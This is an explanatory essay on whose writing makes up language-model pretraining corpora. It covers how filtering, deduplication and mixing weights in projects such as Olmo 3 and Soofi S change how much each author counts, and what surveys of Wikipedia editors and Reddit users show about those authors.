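# Whose Values Does Pretraining Text Carry? Language Model Corpora as an Aggregation of Millions of Authors

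## What is pretraining, and why call it an aggregation of authors?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, and their developers build them in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of existing text, much of it by people who had no idea that a machine would learn from it. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Arguments about the "values" of AI systems tend to concern post-training, since that is where a company decides how its product should behave. But pretraining draws on the writing of far more people, and it is an open question how much of their outlook survives in the finished assistant.

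### From corpus to base model

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the data behind their models, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, so the best-documented examples come from open projects. One is Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models.

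The pretraining corpus is the text on which a model first learns to predict text. Olmo 3's corpus contains about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and other sources. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts. It is about three quarters of an English word, so the corpus is equivalent to more than four trillion words.

Training on the corpus consists entirely of next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Given "The capital of France is", it might put 0.9 on "Paris" and spread the rest over "a", "the", "located" and thousands of others. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token the author actually wrote would get slightly more probability next time. It does this trillions of times.

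*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a pretrained model as approximating the conditional patterns of its corpus, or roughly which words tend to follow which. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution built to approximate the distribution of texts in a language. The closer the approximation, the better the model, and a perfect model would match the distribution exactly. By that standard, a model that reproduces the prejudices of its corpus in their original proportions is working as designed. Pretraining does not distinguish facts that many authors repeat from attitudes that many authors share.

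The model at the end of pretraining, before any tuning, is the base model. It continues documents, which is not quite the same as answering questions. OpenAI's researchers illustrated the difference with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed it a short program and asked what one of the lists in the code was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, A to D, and left it there. When they asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. Both replies make sense if one thinks about where such sentences occur on the web, in exam papers and in lists of writing exercises. (The researchers picked these prompts to make the point, and GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.)

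The boundary has blurred since then. Olmo 3's base stage includes "midtraining" on a further 100 billion tokens, into which the developers deliberately mixed instructions with answers and worked reasoning. So a recent base model is already partly trained as an assistant, which makes it a less reliable guide to what the web contains.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts and the answers it should give. One example might pair "Explain photosynthesis to a six-year-old" with a friendly paragraph about plants and sunlight. To make InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such examples, and the resulting set held about 13,000 prompts. Current sets are much larger, and people write a smaller share of them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026),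 whose experiments follow the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million SFT examples, and Ettinger and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to generate many of the examples that teach Olmo to use tools.

The next stage is preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred answers. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job. The model drafts two replies, a lecture on loyalty and a question about savings, and a rater picks the question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses thousands of such choices to train a separate reward model that scores new answers. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant toward answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant's probabilities directly from the pairs. Both methods normally include a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version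 of the model (the KL penalty), so that version still influences the result.

The rater can be a model instead of a person. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a second model compares responses. Olmo 3's preference stage does not require anyone to compare responses, because the developers pair each chosen response with one from a weaker model. Olmo 3's training then ends with reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

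This order is still standard. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that was saved after each stage: pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer documents, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes much the same sequence as usual practice, but proposes a single formulation that would let developers mix the stages freely.

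Pretraining takes most of the time and computation used to train a model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days of a 56-day schedule, and post-training took the other nine. The gap was wider for InstructGPT. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. These figures don't measure how much each stage influences the model, though. A short stage can evidently change a great deal, since Ouyang and colleagues also found that their raters preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

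### Two authors, one set of probabilities

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's inputs into one output. Voting is a familiar example, and Conitzer and colleagues show that the same ballots can produce different winners under different rules. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and discards the narrowest result if the results form a cycle, picks B.

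Pretraining can be seen as a rule of this kind. Suppose a corpus has two authors, Ana and Ben, who both use the phrase "With breakfast I drink". Ana writes it 30 times, ending with "tea" 27 times and "coffee" 3 times. Ben writes it 10 times, ending with "tea" once and "coffee" 9 times. A model that is given only those four words and predicts as well as possible will match the corpus proportions. Since 28 of the 40 sentences end with "tea", it will give "tea" a probability of 70% and "coffee" 30%.

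| | Times written | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 90% | 10% |
| Ben | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| Model trained on both | 40 | 70% | 30% |
| Each person counted equally | | 50% | 50% |

The 70% matches neither author. It leans toward tea only because Ana wrote three times as much as Ben. Nobody minds this with breakfast drinks, but some people would mind it with phrases such as "A good daughter should" or "The government ought to".

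The example is too simple because a real model has far more than four words of context, and that context often contains clues about the writer. If a page opens with the weather in Lancashire, and only Ana writes about Lancashire, a good model will shift its predictions toward Ana's habits. The model blends the authors completely only when the preceding text doesn't indicate who is writing. Otherwise, it can distinguish them and imitate either one.

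Pretraining can be called aggregation even though nobody voted, because the definition asks only for inputs from many people and a single output. Ana was writing about breakfast and expressed no view on how a machine should talk, which seems a good reason not to call pretraining democratic. But social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies rules for aggregation, already covers more than votes. Conitzer and colleagues list judgments about propositions and subjective probabilities among the things it aggregates. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) goes much further. It treats each sentence in a corpus as a sample from a society's collective experience of the world, and pretraining as an attempt to model the collective process that produced the sentences. This is a theoretical proposal, and reading the result as the outlook of a whole society would require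 assuming that the corpus samples that society fairly. The smaller claim that pretraining merges the habits of whoever is in the corpus does not need that assumption.

There is no list of the people who wrote the text in a trillion-token corpus, so who they are has to be inferred from indirect traces. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (2026) reports that there was no cleaned, ready-to-use pretraining dataset that linked texts to their authors under anonymous identifiers, so the researchers built one, with more than 150,000 authors from blogs, Reddit, Twitter, product reviews and similar sources. The dataset is useful for research, but it covers a tiny group compared with the population behind a corpus of that size.

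### One principal, many authors

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people want, which raises the question of which people. Researchers have mostly described it as fitting one AI system to the wishes of one person or organisation. This is the single-principal framing, a principal being the term in economics and law for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) notes that most work on value alignment had involved one human and one AI system, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls the traditional problem "single-single" alignment.

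*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual formal model of RLHF, which assumes a single human whose desires fit some reward function and treats each piece of feedback as that human's judgment plus random noise. Actual raters disagree, with agreement rates between 63% and 77% in the studies the paper cites. Because the model includes only one human, this disagreement is counted as noise, and the majority wins where preferences differ.

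Many researchers find this too narrow and have tried to broaden it. Ouyang and colleagues say they are aligning to their contractors (mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia), to themselves as writers of the contractors' instructions, and to the customers whose prompts they trained on. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes experiments that vary who supplies the feedback and how the developer combines it. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) considers cases where one answer must serve a whole group, such as friends planning a trip. It argues that a model judging such answers in a single pass gives the members implicit weights that can shift from one call to the next. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts the user, the designer, the company and anyone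 the system affects as possible principals.

The people on these lists give instructions or feedback, use the system, or live with its effects. No one is listed for having written the pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues mention in half a sentence that a model's behaviour also depends on the underlying model and its training data, then turn to the fine-tuning data.

Part of the explanation is how the post-training objective is written. It has a term for reward, which traces back to raters and whoever instructed them, but it takes the base model as given. Casper and colleagues call a base model pretrained on web text "a convenient initialization – not a principled one". A better reason is that the people who wrote the pretraining text are not principals. Someone who posted a recipe in 2009 delegated nothing and has no obvious claim that an assistant should speak for her. It seems right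 to leave her out of the group whose wishes the system should serve, even though its parameters may contain her habits of thought and phrase.

Whether that matters depends on what one thinks a base model is. *Relative Principals* contrasts AI agents with human ones, such as employees, who arrive with values of their own. It says an AI agent has no inherent values, only the objective functions that people program into it. If that is right, the values of the people who wrote the pretraining text don't matter, because the base model is a neutral instrument until a developer gives it a purpose. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the base model's biases can persist through RLHF. For example, if sounding confident and being correct go together in the base model's output, the reward model will learn that confidence is good, and training will reinforce it. They don't measure how often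 this happens.

### Four links

The claim that pretraining text carries its authors' values into the finished assistant consists of four claims, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

1. The authors are a skewed group. They differ from humanity at large in ways that bear on values. This fails if the corpus turns out to be a tolerable cross-section, or if its authors are unusual only in things like spelling and hobbies.
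2. Training weights the authors by text. People count in proportion to how many of their tokens the model trains on, as Ana and Ben did. This fails if models pick up some patterns far out of proportion to how often they occur.
3. The base model carries the skew, so that when a prompt leaves the matter open its answers lean toward the heavily weighted authors. This fails if a base model can imitate everyone in the corpus and has no lean of its own.
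4. Post-training leaves some of the skew in place. This fails if a few million examples and a round of preference optimization are enough to replace it with whatever the developer and the raters wanted.

Each link needs its own test, because evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. A survey showing that some group is over-represented on the web is not yet evidence about any assistant. And if an assistant's opinions resemble those of, say, young American graduates, the cause may be the corpus, the 40 contractors, or the people who wrote the contractors' instructions.

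## What text goes into a corpus, and who decides how much each source counts?

The breakfast example assumed that every sentence Ana and Ben wrote reached the model exactly once, which isn't true of any large corpus. Before training, developers discard most pages from the open web, shorten others and repeat a favoured few several times. Each of these steps changes how much an author counts, though developers rarely have authors in mind. Mostly they want a model that does well on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code.

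### From crawl to training batch

A jeweller in Osaka might sell earrings through an English-language web page with a paragraph about the workshop, a few lines of Japanese, a price list and many photographs. Whether a model ever learns from that page depends on a sequence of programs. Ettinger and colleagues describe this sequence for Olmo 3 and give page counts along the way.

The page starts in Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies a large part of the web and publishes the copies as snapshots. The Olmo team used 104 snapshots, which together held 252.6 billion documents. Many of these were copies of the same pages, made in different months.

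Next, a program strips out the formatting code and keeps the words, so the jeweller's photographs disappear. Simple rules then remove spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages that repeat themselves. A small classifier guesses the language of each remaining page, and the Olmo team kept only the pages it labelled English. A short page with a price list and some Japanese could fail several of these tests.

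Deduplication follows in three passes. The first removes exact copies. The second removes near-copies, such as the same article under two different site headers, and keeps the most recent version. The third cuts long passages that recur across pages, such as boilerplate.

Deduplication changes how much each source counts. On the raw web, a press release that a thousand sites reprint has a thousand times the weight of one that nobody picks up. After deduplication, the two count about the same. Ettinger and colleagues knew that removing copies would discard some information about quality, since earlier research had found that heavily copied pages tend to be slightly better. They removed the copies anyway so that they could later choose which text to repeat.

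| Stage in the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The last drop in the table comes from sorting pages by topic and quality. One classifier assigns each page to one of 24 topics, such as politics or software development. Another, trained on examples of good and bad text, gives it a quality score. The good examples were OpenHermes-2.5 (instructions with answers, mostly written by AI models), ELI5 (a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations) and two collections of chatbot conversations. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if it reads like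 a helpful answer to a question.

About one in eighty documents from the snapshots went into the mix. That ratio overstates how selective the process is, because so many of the excluded documents were duplicates. About a third of the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication were included.

### Setting the mixing weights

After cleaning the pool, the developers still have to decide how much of each source to use. A source's mixing weight is its share of the training tokens, which can differ a good deal from its natural size. Ettinger and colleagues published both figures, and the last column below divides one by the other.

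| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Mixing weight | Average times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers from arXiv, a repository for scientific preprints | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
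| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Word for word, someone who wrote a mathematics page counted about eight times as much as the average author in the general web pool.

The weights came from a search procedure. For the web topics, the team trained many small models with 30 million parameters each (the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion). Each small model saw three billion tokens with a different random blend of topics. The rule of thumb is five models per category, so 24 topics call for about 120. The team then measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a set of benchmark questions, fitted a statistical model for each task to predict the score from the blend, and chose the blend with the best predicted average.

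The winning blend had far more science, mathematics, technology and software than the web does. In a test with larger models, it reduced error by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, a measure that falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. Error rose on 13 of the 54 tasks, by at most 0.035.

Whoever picks the benchmarks largely decides how much each source counts. *Olmix* (2026), which sets out this mixing method, scores blends of the 24 topics on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. When Ettinger and colleagues changed the tests to stress question answering, mathematics or coding, they got a different mix each time. A topic gains weight if text about it helps with the tests, so gardening or local politics gains none merely because many people write about it. The team also made some choices by hand, capping how often any source could repeat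 at between four and seven times and fixing the split between web text and code at 75 to 25 while tuning the blend of programming languages.

Within each topic, a page's quality score determines how much it counts. For the previous generation, Olmo 2, the developers kept the top 10% of web pages by classifier score, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Olmo 3 uses a sliding scale. In Ettinger and colleagues' example, pages in the bottom 40% are dropped and pages in the top 5% appear seven times.

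Other open developers also weight sources by repeating them, but choose different numbers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model trained in Munich this spring, and lists nearly every source with the number of times the developers repeated it. High-quality English web text appears three times, English Wikipedia five times, and the best tenth of one German web crawl 8.4 times. The developers gave a repeat count of zero to over four trillion tokens that NVIDIA, the chip company, had labelled "medium quality".

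Nearly everyone treats Wikipedia as a model of good text. OpenAI repeated it several times in its 2020 training mix for GPT-3, and the Soofi S team did the same, while the Olmo 3 mix used only about two thirds of its Wikipedia pool. Even repeated five times, Wikipedia makes up just 0.2% of the main Soofi S mix. It probably has more influence as an example of good text for quality filters than as training text.

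NVIDIA's own models draw on a wider range of sources. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mix of 19 categories. Web pages, some rewritten by a model, make up about 49% of tokens in the first phase of pretraining and 38% in the second. The rest includes code, academic and legal text, and Reddit. In the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, 19 languages other than English, from Arabic to Thai, together make up only 5% of the tokens, according to the Soofi S developers' comparison table.

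### Whose pages the filters drop

None of these tables lists authors' gender, income or home town. To find out whether filters favour some people over others, researchers need text that comes with information about who wrote it, and two studies obtained such text.

OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier trained to distinguish two sets of text. The first set contains Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The second is a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier gives each new page a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles the first set, and a higher score raises the page's chance of getting into the corpus. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* at the top.

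Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on American high-school newspapers. School newspapers suit the test because people of the same age produce the same kind of writing in very different places. The researchers collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and matched each school to official data on its area, such as house prices and the share of adults with degrees.

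Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, scores were about one percentage point higher for each doubling of local house prices, each 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, and each 14-point rise in the share of people living in urban areas. The regression puts a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000, about 13 points above one in a fully rural county, where 15% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. Still, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

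Subject matter had a much larger effect on scores than the wealth of a student's area. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by five points.

Gururangan and colleagues also found that the score mostly doesn't track what people would normally call quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored the same. Examiners' marks on English exam essays correlated only weakly with the score (0.12), which depended far more on the essay question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction. The score can fairly be described as measuring how closely a text resembles Wikipedia, books and popular news.

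School newspapers are a small part of the web, and all their authors are American. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers the web more broadly. For 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl, it pairs the "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, with another page from the same site. It then uses software to extract the owners' interests, occupation and country from their descriptions.

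About three quarters of the sites studied belong to organisations. Among the individuals who run sites, the largest group works in the arts, design, sport and media. Most sites that name a place are in the United States or the United Kingdom. The pool is therefore skewed before any filtering, although the researchers could only study sites that describe themselves in English.

They then ran ten filters from earlier language models. One is a set of rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, covering page length, repetition, symbols and common English words. It produced these gaps:

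| Comparison | Least affected: pages removed | Most affected: pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Law: 19% | Women's fashion: 47% |
| Occupation | Counsellors: 16% | Jewellery designers: 42% |
| Region | Northern Europe: 26% | Eastern Asia: 31% |
| Type of owner | Individuals: 25.9% | Organisations: 28.3% |

The Osaka jeweller does badly in most of these rows. Her trade counts against her far more than her region, which accounts for a few points. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from the worst-hit topics and found many product lists, from pages that had probably been mostly pictures.

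Classifiers in the GPT-3 style gave similar results. When the researchers used one of them to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. When they kept only the top tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages and 36% of game designers' remained. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower overall, though the relationship was weak. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its GDP.

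Geography matters most in language filtering. One widely used program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages are in English but full of local names, which the software mistakes for another language. Others have a Chinese or Japanese version of the text alongside the English. Asian pages scored lowest on every language filter even after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. The true gap is probably wider, because the study started with pages that had already passed one English check.

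These figures should be read with caution because Lucy and colleagues tested each filter on its own, while real pipelines apply several, and small gaps may compound or cancel out. Some evidence for compounding comes from image-caption data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a filter for image-caption pairs and found that some groups already scarce in the raw data lost a larger share than well-represented groups did. Text filters work differently, so this evidence is only suggestive.

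The other reason is that topic and occupation are not values, so a corpus with few texts by home inspectors may represent human opinion just as well. This argument has limits, though, because what people write about and how they write are related to who they are.

Filters that sort text by style and subject also loosely sort its authors, since someone who writes mostly in the first person about her family is a different kind of author from someone who writes legal commentary.

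### When models choose, rewrite and write the text

Both studies tested filters from the early 2020s. Developers have since changed their methods in ways that probably matter more than any of the gaps above.

Many newer filters define quality as educational value. Typically, a language model grades a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained to predict those grades scores billions more. The Soofi S developers kept only the top tenth of their German crawl by a score of this kind, and the mathematical pages in Olmo 3 had to score at least three out of four. This presumably shifts weight from people who tell stories, argue or sell things to people who explain things. Every page's score also depends on what the grading model rates highly.

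The bigger change is that models now rewrite the corpus. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to rewrite a large set of good but not top-quality web pages with five prompts. This step alone produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. According to the Soofi S comparison, rewritten and other synthetic web text makes up about 32% of tokens in the first phase of the finished mix, while web pages in their original wording make up 19%. The corresponding shares in the Soofi S mix are 30% and 20%.

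When Qwen3 rewrites a page, the wording becomes Qwen3's, but the facts may survive. They may even count for more, because one page can now appear in several versions. It is unclear what happens to the attitudes in the original, since the developers judged the rewritten text by benchmark scores.

The evidence on whether rewriting web pages is worthwhile is mixed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared original web pages with question-and-answer rewrites of the same pages, late in the training of an eight-billion-parameter model. The average scores were 0.440 and 0.441, and the developers chose the original pages because they did slightly better on knowledge and mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues tried five kinds of rewritten text from NVIDIA's collection and found that one beat ordinary web pages on some tasks, while the other four did worse.

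Olmo 3's developers therefore limited the main 5.9 trillion tokens to naturally occurring text and saved synthetic text for midtraining, where it makes up more than half of the 100 billion tokens. For one synthetic set, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit threads from academic forums into multiple-choice questions, which replaced the users' own questions, arguments and jokes. Another set, made up of questions about Wikipedia passages, contains three billion tokens, more than the Wikipedia text in the main mix.

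Translation similarly changes how much each source counts. NVIDIA used Qwen3 to translate web pages from nine languages into English, then kept the ones that its quality classifiers rated highly. A Polish or Japanese author's page can therefore enter the English part of the corpus if its translation scores well. After training had begun, NVIDIA discovered that the classifiers were giving high scores to translated advertisements and small talk. For the released version, it filtered the translations again with a language model, which removed about 10.6% of the tokens.

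Some synthetic text deals with values directly. Nemotron 3 Ultra's corpus includes multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, built from two research collections of everyday situations and social norms. Qwen3 generated the reasoning for some of the answers. These questions are a small part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, but they mean that American developers teach a model moral reasoning, before any post-training, with text from a Chinese company's model that was trained on text by millions of authors.

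Developers know which text they rewrote themselves, but they know much less about web pages that someone else wrote with a chatbot. The Olmo 3 crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and none of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for web pages checks whether a person wrote them. The quality filter may well favour AI-written pages, because its good examples include chatbot conversations. NVIDIA's trouble with translated advertisements also suggests this, since fluent prose from a model scored well despite having little content. Neither observation shows how much AI-written text gets into the corpus.

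Some human authors are also leaving the corpus. A website owner can publish a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers to keep out, and many news publishers now use it against AI companies. The crawler that collected academic papers for Olmo 3 obeyed these files and did not get around paywalls. When a publisher opts out, its journalists lose their weight in the corpus and the remaining authors gain a little. The publisher may want this. Lucy and colleagues point out that removal from a corpus isn't always a harm, because some people would rather not be in it.

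Licensing can bring such text back. The Soofi S developers paid for Genios, an archive of 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications, and included it twice, which made it 1.3% of their main mix. This route is open to publishers with large archives, but the jeweller in Osaka, who can block a crawler, is unlikely to be offered a contract.

### What developers disclose

All of these figures come from developers who chose to publish them, and most developers don't. According to the Soofi S developers, the common practice is to give only a total token count. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-3 in 2020. It described its filter well enough for Gururangan and colleagues to rebuild it, but did not say where the books in the training data came from. In 2024, Lucy and colleagues complained that some developers described their filtering too vaguely for others to reproduce it,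 or not at all.

Open developers still differ in how much they disclose. The Olmo 3 mix is public in full, while NVIDIA publishes most of its datasets and a chart of the proportions. The Soofi S developers promise enough detail for others to rebuild about 99% of their mix, all but the licensed newspapers. They also warn that their token counts for the two main phases are approximate, because the dataset descriptions they used measure tokens in different ways.

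The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. How useful the summary is depends on its detail. A list of sources would show that a company used Wikipedia and Common Crawl, which most people would have guessed. It would not show whether the company used Wikipedia five times over or only two thirds of it, what kinds of text the quality filter favored, or how much of the "web text" a model had rewritten. These settings determine how much an author counts, and for the most widely used assistants they remain unknown outside the companies.

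## Who wrote the text?

People who worry about who wrote a pretraining corpus usually describe the writers as English-speaking, Western, male and active online. Surveys can check parts of this description, but the websites whose contributors have been surveyed supply little of the text. Wikipedia has by far the best records of its contributors, but it made up 0.04% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix. General web pages made up 76%, and nobody has taken a census of the people who wrote them.

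### Wikipedia's editors

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects, surveys their editors every two years in *Community Insights*. In the latest published round, from March and April 2024, 80% of editors identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). Respondents could choose several categories, and 4% preferred not to say. The share of women is slightly higher among editors in the United States, at 16–18%. The Foundation sent invitations for the next round on 16 April 2026, but analysis had not begun by late June, according to the project page for *Community Insights 2026*.

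The share of women among Wikipedia editors has changed little since researchers first measured it. A worldwide study in 2008 put it at 13%, the Foundation's 2011 survey at 9%, and the round before the latest at 13% again, as Wiki Education's *Diversifying Wikipedia’s U.S. editors* (2023) noted. A paragraph from 2007 may still be in the crawl, but because the share has been stable, today's editors are a fair stand-in, at least on gender, for the people who were editing then.

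These surveys probably undercount women, because people choose whether to answer. In 2013 Hill and Shaw compared an earlier international survey of Wikipedia users with a Pew survey representative of the American population. Women made up 49% of American Wikipedia readers in the Pew survey but only 40% in the international one, so female readers had evidently been less willing than male readers to respond. Assuming that female editors were equally reluctant, Hill and Shaw raised women's estimated share of all editors from 12.7% to 16.1%. The same proportional correction would raise the 2024 figure of 14% to about 18%, still far below half.

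Wikipedia's readers are more gender-balanced than its editors, and women make up roughly 47% of readers. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, also described a smaller gender gap in a survey that covered both readers and contributors.

It is harder to say how much the editors' gender changes the articles. About 20% of the biographies on English Wikipedia are about women, which could reflect who writes them. It could also reflect the newspapers and histories that editors rely on, as Katherine Maher, a former head of the Foundation, has argued. University courses in which students edit Wikipedia provide a partial test. Between 2010 and 2014, women made up 61% of the participants in Wiki Education's courses, and their contributions moved the encyclopedia's content away from pop culture and science and toward the social sciences and humanities. But the students differed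 from ordinary editors in ways other than gender, such as editing for a class.

### From accounts to text

A survey of editors counts each person once, while a corpus counts each person by the text they wrote. On English Wikipedia those two counts are very different. Wikipedia's own page about its editors gives these figures:

| English Wikipedia | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Registered | 50.6 million |
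| Have ever made an edit | about 15 million |
| Made at least one edit in 2024 | 775,435 |
| Made an edit in the past 30 days | 309,329 |
| Make 100 or more edits in a given month | just over 5,000 |

About half of the accounts that edited in 2024 were new, and a new account's first edit is often its last. Fewer than 2% of the accounts active in a month together make at least half a million edits that month. In the breakfast example, Ana wrote three times as much as Ben, but someone who makes 100 edits every month makes 1,200 times as many in a year as someone who edits only once.

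Edit counts don't measure how much text each editor wrote, though, because one edit can add a comma or two thousand words. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that approved bots make nearly 40% of edits. These programs update statistics, repair links and undo vandalism, so they probably add little to the prose.

Bots write whole Wikipedia articles in some languages. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, had 6.1 million Wikipedia articles at the start of 2025, more than any language except English and twice as many as German. Seets and colleagues note that the Cebuano edition has relatively few active users. The linguist Sverker Johansson built Lsjbot, a program that creates articles in Cebuano and Swedish. A model that learned Cebuano from Wikipedia would learn much of it from text this program generated.

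Concentration makes the text more male than the editors if the heaviest editors are more often men, as they seem to be on Wikipedia. In a 2009 survey by the Foundation, women made up only 6% of the editors with more than 500 edits, and the average man had made twice as many edits as the average woman. The latest survey found 80 men for every 14 women. If the 2009 ratio still holds and each woman makes 10 edits and each man 20, the women make 140 edits and the men 1,600, so men are 85% of the editors but make 92% of the edits. The ratio is old, but it is plausible that men still make more edits on average.

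### Reddit's users and Reddit's writers

Reddit is a site of themed forums where users post links and comments and vote on them. Developers train language models on its threads, and OpenAI used pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts as examples of good text when it built the filter for GPT-3's training data.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026, and a quarter said they ever use Reddit.

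| Comparison | Group more likely to use Reddit | Group less likely to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men: 27% | Women: 23% |
| Age | 18–29: 40% | 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | College graduates: 36% | High school or less: 12% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more: 36% | Under $30,000: 16% |
| Party | Democrats and leaners: 32% | Republicans and leaners: 20% |
| Where they live | Suburban: 29% | Rural: 16% |

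The gender gap is the smallest in the table, although Reddit has a reputation as a male site. If the population has about as many men as women, these figures imply that roughly 54% of American Reddit users are men. College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who stopped at high school, and adults under 30 are more than six times as likely as those over 65.

Today's Reddit users may not resemble the people who wrote the older threads. Gottfried and Park (2025) reported in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* that 26% of American adults used Reddit that year, up from 18% in 2021. Pew changed its survey methods in between, so part of the rise may be an artefact. Even so, a fair number of current users probably joined after much of the text in existing corpora was written.

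Pew also covers only Americans, who are now a minority of Reddit's audience. In the third quarter of 2025 the site had 51.6 million daily users in the United States and 64.4 million elsewhere, according to BestMediaInfo's *Reddit Q3 ad revenue rises 74% to $549 million*. The foreign audience had grown by 31% in a year and the American audience by 7%. In Reddit's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), managers described machine translation, offered in 30 languages, as a major driver of growth abroad.

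Growth in Reddit's foreign readership is poor evidence of growth in its foreign authors. For example, someone in São Paulo who reads a translated thread about car repair joins Reddit's Brazilian audience but adds no text by reading it. If a crawler collects the translated page, the corpus gains Portuguese text whose original author may well live in Ohio.

Most American visitors don't write anything either. EMARKETER's *Reddit revenues jump 68%, but US audience growth cools* reports that 23.1 million daily American users, or 45% of the American total, were logged in. Posting requires an account, so on a typical day more than half of the audience could not have posted without logging in first. The logged-in users include people who only read or vote. Votes can influence a GPT-3-style filter, but they add no text.

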